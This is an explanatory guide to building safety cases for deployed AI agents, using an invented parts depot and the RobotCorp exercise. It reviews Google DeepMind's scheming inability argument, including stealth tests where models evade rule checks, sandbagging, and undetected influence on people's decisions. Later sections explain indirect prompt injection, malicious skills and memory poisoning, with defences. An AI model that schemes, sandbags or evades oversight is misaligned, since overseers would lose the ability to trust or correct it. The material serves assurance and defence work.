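This is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

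Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information, though the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and a customer should read that list before the findings.

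Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced employee-like access for six METR staff, which is more access than its other evaluators have. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, which is close to what a rail assessor does. Its work at OpenAI addresses four claims:

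- Training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim is especially important because the others partly depend on it. If a model could conceal its reasoning, the absence of visible attempts would be weak evidence. A customer reading Apollo Research's reports should check the detectability result first.

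### The critique from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York raise the more basic objection that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Researchers justify the approach by its use in other dangerous industries, but that justification fails if they leave out what those industries do.

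Part of the objection is about timing. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and ask whether a finished model is safe for a certain period. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. An equivalent case for a model would explain why the developer chose the model's architecture and what was removed from the training data. It would also cover monitoring after release and eventual withdrawal from service.

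They also find too little hazard analysis, although safety engineers build their cases on it. Without it, a safety case can become mere paperwork, or "paper safety". The depot's analysis, for example, identified a buyer's leave as a possible cause of missing orders, which no test of the model's abilities would have found.

The third problem is a missing warrant, the argument that connects evidence to a claim. The AI Security Institute's hacking template links test evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". If a model failed all 50 practice attacks, a reader would still need reasons to believe that the practice tasks were no harder than real attacks, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that real attackers would not have better tools.

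Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues' implication that arguments from a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. The York view is almost the opposite: the more powerful and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people around it.

### The developers' reply and the York alternative

The critique, from March 2026, mostly concerns research papers and predates OpenAI's guidelines for training. Those guidelines are the developers' best answer on timing, because OpenAI now wants a safety argument before a training run continues and can stop the run if the argument fails. The vetoes and the personal accountability of senior leaders also bring OpenAI closer to the York view of organisations.

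Developers can defend their reliance on testing too. Aircraft designers can predict much of an aircraft's behaviour from its design, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so their safety cases have to rely more on testing the trained model. The hacking template also began with a list of ways to misuse the model, which is at least a partial hazard analysis. A developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every customer's circumstances, so it has reason to focus on severe dangers that could arise almost anywhere.

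This reply is weaker on hazards. OpenAI's guidelines arrange the technical argument by safeguard: alignment training, containment and monitoring. A hazard analysis starts from losses, so it can reveal a danger that no existing safeguard addresses. The point about unknown customers is reasonable, but the depot still has to analyse the hazards of its own use.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli, Hawkins and colleagues offers a way to connect the two levels. A balanced case considers safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical arguments so that a reader can trace each claim and see who is accountable. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and putting in effort in proportion to risk.

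In practice, the authors argue about the whole system and treat the model as one part of it. Applied to the depot, the reasoning would run roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the agent's use is justified, given who benefits and who bears the risk. Mechanics, buyers and passengers may all be affected differently.
2. Identify the hazards of ordering parts at this depot, and decide what the whole system must do about each.
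3. Derive what the model must do. It might have to refer a case to a buyer whenever a fault report names two possible parts.
4. Look for evidence that it does so, from the depot's trials and from the developer.
5. Look for new hazards that come from the model's general abilities, such as an agent that finds an unplanned way to complete an order.

Developers usually begin near the last two steps. The BIG argument can still use their evidence, but the evidence has to support a requirement that came from the system above it. A report on sabotage could help with the fifth step, but it would not support the requirement about ambiguous fault reports, and the depot would see that gap immediately.

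Habli helped write both the critique and the BIG argument, so the BIG argument doesn't independently confirm the critique. The method also can't produce evidence that a developer withholds. If the depot can't learn how a model changed between versions, a whole-system case will show which requirements that affects, but the depot will still have to meet them some other way.

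## Try to reuse a model developer's safety case

A customer who obtains a developer's safety case still has to work out whether it supports any part of their own. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried this with a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp has a safety case for software that people write, but its chief executive now wants an AI coding agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write some of that software. Google DeepMind had published an argument that this model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals). Barrett and colleagues examined whether RobotCorp could use the argument as a component safety case.

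The trial was a paper exercise in which four people spent 12 weeks playing the experts who write the case and the manager who relies on it. Nobody built the agent or tested its controls, and the four published the case unfinished. They also devised tests of whether a manager understands such a case, but nobody has taken them. The trial therefore can't show that RobotCorp's design would work, but it records in detail where a customer gets stuck.

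### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). A later review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), examines it claim by claim. In simplified form, the reasoning runs:

1. People under a company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at avoiding notice.
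2. AI agents will work under similar oversight and resemble people in the ways that matter. A model with bad goals would therefore need "top human-level" stealth, the ability to get around oversight.
3. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its setting.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
5. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it had bad goals.

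This is an inability argument, so Google DeepMind did not have to establish what the model's goals were. The fourth step depends on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model handles customer-support requests and can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The model scores best if it works out how the checks operate. In the awareness test, a setting limits how much text the model can produce at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the model has to detect the limit and change the setting.

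According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 trials on 8 of the 11 awareness tests and had low success rates on 3 of the 5 stealth tests. At 95% confidence, 50 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Such results can show that a model doesn't reliably pass a test, but they can't by themselves support the very low probability that RobotCorp will need.

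### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They praised the clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests as open source, but they could not tell exactly what the argument covered. Google DeepMind had not set a threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers used losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

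They also rejected the first step, about people under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Ordinary controls let both changes through, so neither required stealth.

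The CrowdStrike outage is enough to disprove the claim as written, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage, but the CrowdStrike outage still matters to a company like RobotCorp, where a coding agent could make the same kind of mistake.

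Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to the argument and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model does not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use.

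The reviewers judged the argument by the standard needed for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used it for one. Google later described this approach to misalignment as exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk, so some of the criticism may concern a use that Google never intended. That is a fair defence of Google DeepMind's research, but it doesn't help a customer who has to decide whether to deploy.

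### RobotCorp's system and its claim

RobotCorp's system boundary includes the model as RobotCorp has set it up and the model's scaffold (the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory). It also includes the agent's permissions, the checks on its code, the monitoring of RobotCorp's other computer systems and the robots' protective features. The model as Google supplies it, the internet and RobotCorp's corporate departments are outside the boundary. RobotCorp relies on these but does not assure them, so they belong in the middle group of the depot's dependency list.

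The top claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the whole lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. A robot running that code might injure somebody years later, so the two periods are compatible only if the three months refer to when the agent writes the code.

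The team divided the permitted risk among three sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Share of the limit | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left it to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left it to another separate case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Developed part of the argument |

The shares add up to 1 in 10,000, but three-quarters of the permitted risk depends on cases that the team did not write. One of those cases covers mistakes, the depot's main concern. A deployer who copies this structure should probably start with the case that covers mistakes.

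Scheming has two branches. In one, the agent causes harm through the robots' software, and the team gives three reasons why this is unlikely:

- The model lacks the ability to scheme, which is Google DeepMind's argument.
- Checks on the code prevent or detect harmful changes before they enter the product.
- Physical limits on the robot, which software cannot override, stop bad code from hurting anyone.

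The other branch covers harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances or the evidence for the safety case. If the agent helps to write the tests meant to catch its errors, passing them is weaker evidence that it is safe. The team gave the whole 1 in 40,000 to the first branch and has not yet given the second a figure, so any risk assigned to the second would take the total above 1 in 40,000.

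The figures also show what RobotCorp would have to achieve without Google DeepMind's argument. Suppose the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage in three months, and the code checks and the physical limits each miss 1 attempt in 200. If they fail independently, the chance of harm is

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

If the agent tried 50 times, each control would have to miss no more than about 1 in 1,400 attempts. Barrett and colleagues had not yet gathered evidence that either control works this well.

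### The doubts that mattered most

The team listed 18 defeaters, of which 11 concern the argument that the model lacks the ability to scheme. One of the most serious is that Google DeepMind used the same kind of test for both abilities. The argument seems to have a built-in reserve, because the model would be harmless if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing both is

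0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

But a model that recognises artificial tasks might deliberately do badly on all of them, which researchers call sandbagging. Both sets of tests would then be wrong, and the chance of missing both abilities would be closer to 10%. When Google looked for sandbagging in the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, it found transcripts in which the model recognised that its setting was artificial, but no examples of sandbagging. That is somewhat reassuring, though reading transcripts reveals sandbagging only if it leaves signs in them.

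Another serious doubt is that the scaffold may add abilities the tested model did not have. Tools give an agent more ways to act, and memory lets it build up knowledge of its surroundings over many sessions. At the depot, for example, an agent with a memory might learn which buyer approves referrals fastest, and then send that buyer all its doubtful orders. A model that starts each test afresh could not do this. Even accurate results from the developer may therefore be weak evidence about the agent that the customer has built.

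The target itself also has a defeater, which Barrett and colleagues rate as moderate. Nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident they were in it. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months, it would be accepting a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year of unacceptable harm, which is defined to include a death. The figure may be defensible, but without a derivation nobody can say whether the controls should be ten times stronger.

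More evidence will not remove every doubt. The team worried that employees may change how they work in ways nobody can foresee as they get used to the agent. They rated this concern as high and did not think better arguments could solve it.

The team had more success with Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. The assumption contained no measurable quantity, so no result could count against it. They withdrew it because "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They claimed instead that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a stated proportion of deliberately harmful test changes, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Four of the ten defeaters about oversight then no longer applied, because all four were objections to the idea that a human reviewer can outwit the agent. RobotCorp still has to choose the proportion and run the tests, and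 the new claim may turn out to be false.

### Why the argument could not be reused

The main obstacle was that Google DeepMind's claim depended on oversight inside Google, and RobotCorp would receive the model without Google's reviewers, monitoring or procedures. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the argument therefore relied on controls outside the model, although Google DeepMind presented it as an argument about inability. A railway would have the same problem if a signal were safe only when the manufacturer's staff operated it.

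The harm threshold was also much too high. RobotCorp's limit of $10 million is one hundredth of the $1 billion that the reviewers assumed for Google. Even a flawless argument that an agent won't cause billion-dollar harm would not rule out a $50 million loss or a worker's death. RobotCorp also could not simply lower the figure in the claim and keep the same test evidence, because an agent probably needs less stealth to slip one dangerous line past a small company's reviewers than to cause a global disaster.

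Finally, the argument had unresolved defeaters, and Phuong and colleagues had themselves identified several of them. For example, they acknowledged that an AI may act faster than its overseers and that the human results used for comparison were few and noisy. Admitting these doubts was good practice, but a customer who adopts the argument inherits them. RobotCorp's draft still includes the inability argument as additional support, although the team calls it flawed elsewhere in the same case. The team recognises the inconsistency and expects to delete the argument.

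An inability argument that assumed nothing about oversight would have been very useful to RobotCorp, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to make one for the most capable models as their abilities grow. A case that the model is trustworthy in any setting would also be enough, but they don't know of one. For now, customers have to write their own arguments about controls.

### How the decision changed

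RobotCorp's team first considered approving the agent for general use in the company. After finding the problems with Google DeepMind's argument, they limited the proposed use to the product developers, so that the agent would not work on the company's safety tools. They still had no evidence that the new controls would work, so they changed the decision again, to whether the head of product development should fund more work on the controls and the evidence. A later review would decide on deployment.

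This lowers the standard the case must meet. RobotCorp only has to show that it could plausibly demonstrate the agent's safety once the controls exist, not that the agent is safe now. A mistake is also less serious, because the company can stop the work at any time.

The smaller decision still needs its own evidence. Nobody estimated what the controls would cost, how much time the agent would save, or how often false alarms would delay the programmers. Without these estimates, the manager can't tell whether the work is worth funding. One team member also worried that the decision might be the first in an endless series of similar ones. The depot could guard against this by setting a limit in advance, such as £30,000 and three months for trials, and keeping the buyers in charge of ordering if the agent's error rate is still too high at the end.

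### What suppliers should provide

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply three things with a model, modelled on what suppliers of safety-critical components already provide. The examples for the depot are invented:

| What to provide | What it should contain | Example for the depot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Application conditions, as in rail | The assumptions behind the supplier's claim and the customer's obligations | The customer's software must enforce spending limits, because the model may not follow them |
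| Failure analysis | Known ways the model can fail, with reliability data that helps the customer judge how much they matter | How often the model invents a part number when a catalogue search finds nothing |
| Capability data | Test results for an identified configuration, in a form customers can use to decide how strong their controls must be | How often a named version, with named tools, gets around a restriction |

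To use the capability data, the customer also needs to know how the developer ran the tests. The reviewers ask for the prompts, tools, model versions and pass marks, and why those pass marks were chosen. They also want the developer to state which changes to the model would invalidate the results.

Current documents make this hard to establish. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable uses and the approach to evaluation. Google ran the stealth and awareness tests for Gemini 3 Pro on "a similar earlier version", and judged that the final model was not materially more capable. That may well be correct, but customers have to trust Google's judgement.

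A model can also change in ways that ability tests do not measure. Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the 2.5 models on the stealth and awareness tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports simulated tests of what the models choose to do. Overall, Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of the scenarios, but Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp therefore could not assume that evidence about Gemini 2.5 would still hold for a newer model.

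Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives customers little reason to expect a fuller version of the 2025 argument. A model that reaches the framework's "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness gets periodic risk assessments, but Google still requires a safety case only at its critical capability levels.

### What a supplier could object

A supplier could object to sharing details, since publishing exactly how a monitor works, or which attacks defeat it, could help attackers as well as customers. Google's framework allows for "proprietary and sensitive information" even when the company shares its findings with governments. The reviewers accept that some material must stay confidential. They ask developers to say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Suppliers have much less reason to keep the exact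 model version or test conditions secret, since an attacker would gain little from either.

Liability is a harder problem. A supplier that publishes a failure rate may fear that customers will treat it as a guarantee and sue when their own rate is higher. It could protect itself with a condition so broad that nobody can meet it, such as "the customer shall verify every output". The depot would then have a component safety case that moved all the responsibility to the depot and gave it no useful information. The rail standard discourages conditions that users cannot reasonably apply, and a contract could adopt the same rule. A precise condition may also protect the supplier, because it records what the customer agreed to do.

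The objection that a model has unlimited uses applies most strongly to failure rates. A developer can't know how often its model will misread the depot's fault reports, because that depends on how the mechanics write them. But it can use a published set of tasks to measure how often the model ignores a restriction, and customers can compare their own tasks with those. The developer could also begin with a few common uses, such as writing code. Makers of vehicle parts already work this way when they state their assumptions about a vehicle they have not seen.

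### What a deployer can do meanwhile

A deployer shouldn't spend four person-months on a developer's safety case before checking whether it could apply. The reviewers themselves say that, with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Four questions would have revealed most of RobotCorp's problems:

- Whose oversight does the argument rely on, and will the customer have it?
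- How much harm does the claim rule out, and how does that compare with the customer's limit?
- Which model version and scaffold did the developer test?
- Which defeaters are still open, and who has accepted the remaining risk?

Google DeepMind's argument would fail the depot's check at the second question, since a harmful order there can cost as little as £1,000.

An argument that fails this check can still help the depot identify hazards. The depot could copy the open defeaters into its own analysis and ask which apply to ordering parts. For example, "An AI may act faster than its overseers" would lead the depot to ask how many orders the agent could place before a buyer noticed a problem.

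A deployer can also run the developer's published tests on its own agent, with the agent's tools and memory in place. If the agent succeeds, that is a clear warning that it has abilities the developer did not find in the model alone. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that the agent lacks those abilities, for the reasons the reviewers gave.

The deployer can also draft the missing application conditions and ask the supplier to confirm or correct them. The depot might write, "We assume that the model sometimes ignores an instruction not to order brake parts. Please tell us how often." If the supplier does not answer, the depot's case should not rely on that instruction. It would have to rely instead on the agent's login, which should not have permission to order brake parts.

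## Argue about tools and data the deployer does not control

A login that cannot order brake parts limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't make the stock records correct or the supplier punctual. The depot needs an assume-guarantee contract for those, which records what a service guarantees, under what conditions, and what the deployer's own case needs from it. The contract need not be a legal agreement, though one can support it.

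Suppose the supplier guarantees to answer each request within a minute, provided the caller sends no more than 60 requests a minute. The depot needs an answer within two hours. Its argument has three steps:

1. The depot meets the condition, so the agent never sends more than 60 requests a minute.
2. When the condition holds, the service answers within a minute.
3. An answer within a minute is good enough for the depot.

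The third step is easy, and the second needs evidence from the supplier or from trials. The depot is responsible for the first. If the agent looks up 200 parts at once after a busy night, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the supplier has done nothing wrong. The condition on the guarantee has the same role as an application condition in rail.

Few services keep a guarantee every time. Richard and colleagues describe contracts for agents that require compliance with at least a stated probability, and the same idea works for an outside service. The chance that the depot doesn't get what it needs is at most

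P(condition fails) + P(guarantee fails while the condition holds)

If the depot breaks the condition in 1 task in 1,000 and the service breaks its guarantee in 1 in 10,000, the total is 11 failures in 10,000 tasks. Ten of those 11 come from the depot, so a more reliable supplier would hardly help.

### How a safety case records the contract

Ye and Kelly developed a table for such contracts in *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications* (2004), where "COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf. Their example is a prototype that helps military engineers decide whether an aircraft can fly with a faulty part. The proposed design used a commercial database whose internal workings the engineers could not inspect.

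One half of the table holds what the application needs, and the other holds what the engineers can claim about the database. Each half has a goal, a level of assurance and a context, and all three must match. The engineers can fill in the first half before they choose a product:

1. They list the hazards. The main one is that the system understates the risk of flying an aircraft, which could lead to a crash.
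2. They list the ways any suitable database could fail, such as not finding an entry or removing the wrong one.
3. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how failures lead to the hazard, and count the safeguards that stand between each failure and the hazard.
4. They set the level of assurance, from 1 to 4. A failure that could contribute to a catastrophe needs level 4 if there is no other safeguard, level 3 if there is one and level 2 if there are two.

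Nearly every listed database failure could cause the hazard by itself, so those failures needed level 4. The exceptions were late and missing results, because the engineers would then go back to their manual procedure. The depot could make the same exception only after checking that its buyers have time to take over, because a late answer there can cause a harmful omission, even though it doesn't endanger anyone.

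### What to do when the guarantee is too weak

Ye and Kelly expect a perfect match to be rare, mainly because buyers can see little of the product. They deal with differences in context first. A database with a good record in small offices may never have handled the depot's workload, so its record supports a weaker claim at the depot. If the contexts differ too much, the engineers should reject the product.

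The engineers can then make a narrower claim that the evidence supports more strongly. For example, the evidence might only weakly support the claim that a database never loses an entry, but strongly support the claim that it never loses one in a particular configuration. Another part of the system then has to handle the other configurations.

If the claim is broad enough but the evidence for it is weak, the engineers can add a second, separate reason to believe it. In one example from Ye and Kelly, the application needs level 4 but the database reaches only level 2, so they add a level 4 mechanism that detects and handles failed searches. The argument then depends mostly on this mechanism. If the same fault stops both the search and the detection, only the level 2 evidence remains.

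Engineers often put such mechanisms in a wrapper, a piece of software between the bought component and the rest of the system. The right mechanism depends on the failure:

- **A wrong answer:** the wrapper checks whether the answer is plausible, or compares it with the answer from a simpler program.
- **A late or missing answer:** a timer raises the alarm or switches to another method.
- **Stored data that has changed:** the wrapper recalculates a code from the data and compares it with the original code. This doesn't help if somebody typed the wrong number in the first place.

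NASA's *COTS Software Safety Considerations* says that software can be analysed for safety without its source code, contrary to common belief. Most of the useful analysis starts from what the software has to do, and the results can inform the wrapper's design and the limits on use. NASA also warns that people usually analyse a bought operating system when they select it and seldom think about it again. Those who later write applications for it may not be the people who chose it, so each contract should have a named owner.

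### How the British air traffic regulator grades evidence

With Ye and Kelly's levels, engineers must still judge how much evidence is enough. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010) uses a points system to decide this for the software inside equipment bought for air traffic control, such as modems and network routers. The grade depends on how rarely the equipment must fail, which the air traffic provider has already worked out, taking into account the severity of an accident.

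A provider may use the points system only under certain conditions, including these:

- The item is a complete piece of equipment, not software alone.
- Its specification is detailed enough to compare with the safety requirements.
- No requirement is stricter than one failure in 100,000 hours.
- Testers can trigger and observe all the behaviour that matters from outside.
- The wider safety case specifies how staff will monitor the equipment in service.
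- All the copies that the evidence covers have identical hardware and software. A shared part number does not prove this.

The equipment must then score 100 points for integrity, meaning that it keeps working correctly. The main sources of points are:

| Evidence | Up to one failure in 10,000 hours | Up to one failure in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance test, at the factory or on site | 20 each | 10 each |
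| Continuous trial by the buyer, for a week or a month | 50 or 70 | 30 or 40 |
| Continuous trial by the supplier, for one or six system-months | 50 or 60 | 30 or 40 |
| Most that all testing can earn | 90 | 75 |
| One, five or ten system-years of service elsewhere | 10, 40 or 80 | The same |
| The same service by an earlier version with 95% of its code unchanged | 10, 30 or 65 | The same |
| Development process below, at or above the recommended level | 10, 25 or 30 | The same |
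| Supplier's experience and expertise | Up to 20 | Up to 20 |

It needs another 100 points for function, which it earns by passing an acceptance test of every functional safety requirement.

Because points from testing are capped, no product can pass on test results alone. At the stricter grade, a factory test, a month's trial and six months of the supplier's trials add up to 90 points, but only 75 count. The other 25 needed to pass could come from a development process at the recommended level. The provider also has to make an argument about the equipment's design, which usually requires the supplier's help.

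A hosted language model would not qualify, because it is only software and is far more complex than a modem. The scoring of past service is still useful. If a supplier can't show that 95% of the code is unchanged from an older product, that product's record is worth at most 5 points, even after ten system-years.

The points are more generous than statistics would justify. Ten system-years without a failure is 87,600 hours. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the failure rate is below

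3 / 87,600 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is over three times the rate the stricter grade allows. A month without failure shows only that the equipment fails less often than about once in 240 hours. The Civil Aviation Authority accepts that its weights are subjective and reflect good practice in 2005.

It compensates for this low confidence by requiring a safety margin in the target, which grows as confidence falls. In its example, equipment that could acceptably fail once in 100 hours if the rate were certain must aim for once in 1,000 hours with high confidence, 10,000 with medium and 100,000 with low. But the method works only for components that could plausibly be that much more reliable than they need to be. A router might be, but stock records kept by hand probably could not, so the depot has to measure their accuracy.

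The guidance is still formally in force. The UK Civil Aviation Authority lists its *AMC to CAP 670 SW 01* (2010) as "Current", and its *CAP 670* (2019), the main set of air traffic safety requirements, refers providers to that guidance. However, both texts rely on the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* (2008), which a 2017 regulation repealed. The Authority's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026) amended CAP 670 with effect from 7 May 2026 but did not change its software section. A provider should therefore ask the regulator which legal duties the points now satisfy. The regulator had planned a more objective scoring scheme from 2010, but the current version is still the first stage.

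### Requirements for the data itself

A service can run perfectly and still deliver bad data, so the data needs its own requirements. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises against a single rule such as "no corruption", because nobody can test it and different errors have different effects. It suggests separate requirements for accuracy, timeliness, completeness and absence of additional material.

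An illustrative radar requirement allows an aircraft's reported position to be wrong by 2 to 10 nautical miles at most 6 times in 10,000 hours, and updates to be over two seconds late at most 40 times in the same period. The position requirement is strictest in this range because smaller errors may be harmless and very large ones may be too implausible to mislead anybody.

Errors in the depot's stock records also have a dangerous middle range, between harmless and obvious. If a record shows 12 bearings and the shelf holds 11, it rarely matters. If it shows 5,000, somebody will notice. A record that shows two bearings when the shelf is empty is dangerous because it looks normal and the agent won't order any.

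An agent's data also needs a known origin. One of Richard and colleagues' scenarios is a surveillance system that passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which. The depot's agent could do the same by storing "probably discontinued" after a failed search and later treating the note as a fact from the supplier. If each entry includes its source and date, software can stop the agent from relying on its own guesses.

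### Why format and range checks are not enough

An ordinary program that reads a quantity uses it only as a number. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting such a sentence for an agent to find. The attacker doesn't need to contact the agent or log in to the depot's systems.

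Richard and colleagues point out that checks on format, type and range do not prevent this, because the planted text can be valid. The same mistake can occur without an attacker. Suppose a supplier writes a genuine bulletin for engineering managers, correctly advising depots to replace all seals of a certain type before winter. The agent might take the advice as an order and buy a hundred seals.

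It is hard to put a general figure on the risk. Richard and colleagues note that the success of an attack depends on the retrieved content, the wording of the prompt and what users say afterwards. A rate that a developer measured on its model may therefore be a poor guide to the depot's agent. A rate for single attempts can also sound reassuring when it is not. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds and an attacker can make 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

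1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The depot's case should therefore not depend on the agent ignoring instructions in what it reads. For structured data, ordinary software can extract the part number, quantity and date and discard everything else. A field that can hold only a number from the approved-parts list cannot contain an instruction, but the number may still be wrong, so the depot still needs an accuracy requirement.

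Fault reports are harder, because mechanics write them in their own words and the agent has to read them. The depot therefore has to limit what the agent can do after reading them, for example by adding a guard, which is a separate mechanism that can block the agent's orders.

### When the agent chooses its own sources

So far the depot has known which services its agent will use. But agents can also find tools and sources while they work, and the depot can't write a contract for a service it hasn't identified. Test results become harder to interpret too, because the agent may consult different sources when conditions change.

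An agent that chooses which sources to query also affects how complete its information is. The surveillance system in Richard and colleagues' scenario queries sensors to fill the gaps it identifies in its information, so it won't look for data to fill a gap it has missed. Similarly, a depot agent that consults a second catalogue only when it doubts the first will miss errors that look convincing. The depot could have software check a random sample of answers against the second catalogue, whether or not the agent doubts them.

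A deployer can choose between three policies, and each supports a different claim:

| Policy | What the deployer can check in advance | Claim it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of sources | Each named service, with its own contract | The agent meets its error limits when it uses these services | Changes to a service after approval |
| Permitted class with entry checks | The rules for joining, and how well the checks enforce them | The agent meets its limits if every source it uses satisfies the rules | Unsuitable sources that pass the checks |
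| Open access | Only the agent's own powers and the controls around it | Whatever the agent reads, it cannot order brake parts or spend over £2,000 on an order | Whether its orders are correct |

The second policy depends on the quality of the entry checks. Suppose the agent may use any parts seller that passes an automatic check, and 40 sellers apply during the mission. If 5% are unsuitable and the check catches 90% of those, the chance that at least one gets in is

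1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

The agent might then use that seller for many orders, so one missed seller could cause a batch of errors. The depot should limit how much the agent can buy from a new seller and should not let the agent do the entry check itself.

Adding a source can also change who is responsible for a mistake. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a country connects its own system to a coalition's network of agents. The list of approved systems and the division of responsibility among nations are then out of date. A named person should therefore approve each new member of a permitted class, or at least the rule for admitting it.

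Open access is riskiest when the agent can install tools as well as read documents. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has warned of malicious third-party "skills" (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) and of attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*.

The depot can use different policies for different tasks, such as a fixed list for ordering and open access for research into an unusual fault. The research agent should then have no power to order. It should send its findings to a buyer, because sending them straight to the ordering agent could also pass on any planted text.

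### A contract for the stock database

The depot's stock database is a bought product, and stores staff maintain the records. With invented figures, the contract could include these terms:

| What the depot assumes | Check | Action if the check fails | What remains without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy:** at most 1 record in 50 shows stock that isn't there | Staff count 20 random parts a day and review the error rate monthly | Staff look at the shelf before the agent relies on any record | Parts that somebody took after the last count |
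| **Timeliness:** records include every withdrawal over 30 minutes old | Software checks the time of the latest update | The agent treats the stock as unknown and refers the task to a buyer | A withdrawal that nobody logged, since other entries keep the update time recent |
| **Completeness:** a search covers every storeroom | Software searches hourly for a test part in each storeroom | Buyers handle all searches that find nothing | Single records that have gone missing |
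| **Origin:** only stores staff and the purchasing software change records | Software reviews the log of changes every day | Staff count the part and correct its record | False entries from an authorised login |

The depot still has to show that an error rate of 1 in 50 is good enough. Suppose 60 of the 200 daily tasks need a part, which makes 5,400 searches in 90 days. About 108 of them would show stock that isn't there. If 1 in 20 of these errors leads to a harmful omission, the depot should expect 5.4 harmful omissions from this cause alone. That exceeds its limit of 3.6 for all causes, so the guarantee is too weak.

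The depot could ask for better records or, as Ye and Kelly suggest, add a safeguard of its own. Suppose 80% of the errors concern parts with only one or two left on record. If staff look at the shelf in those cases, the expected number of omissions falls to about

5.4 × 0.2 ≈ 1.1

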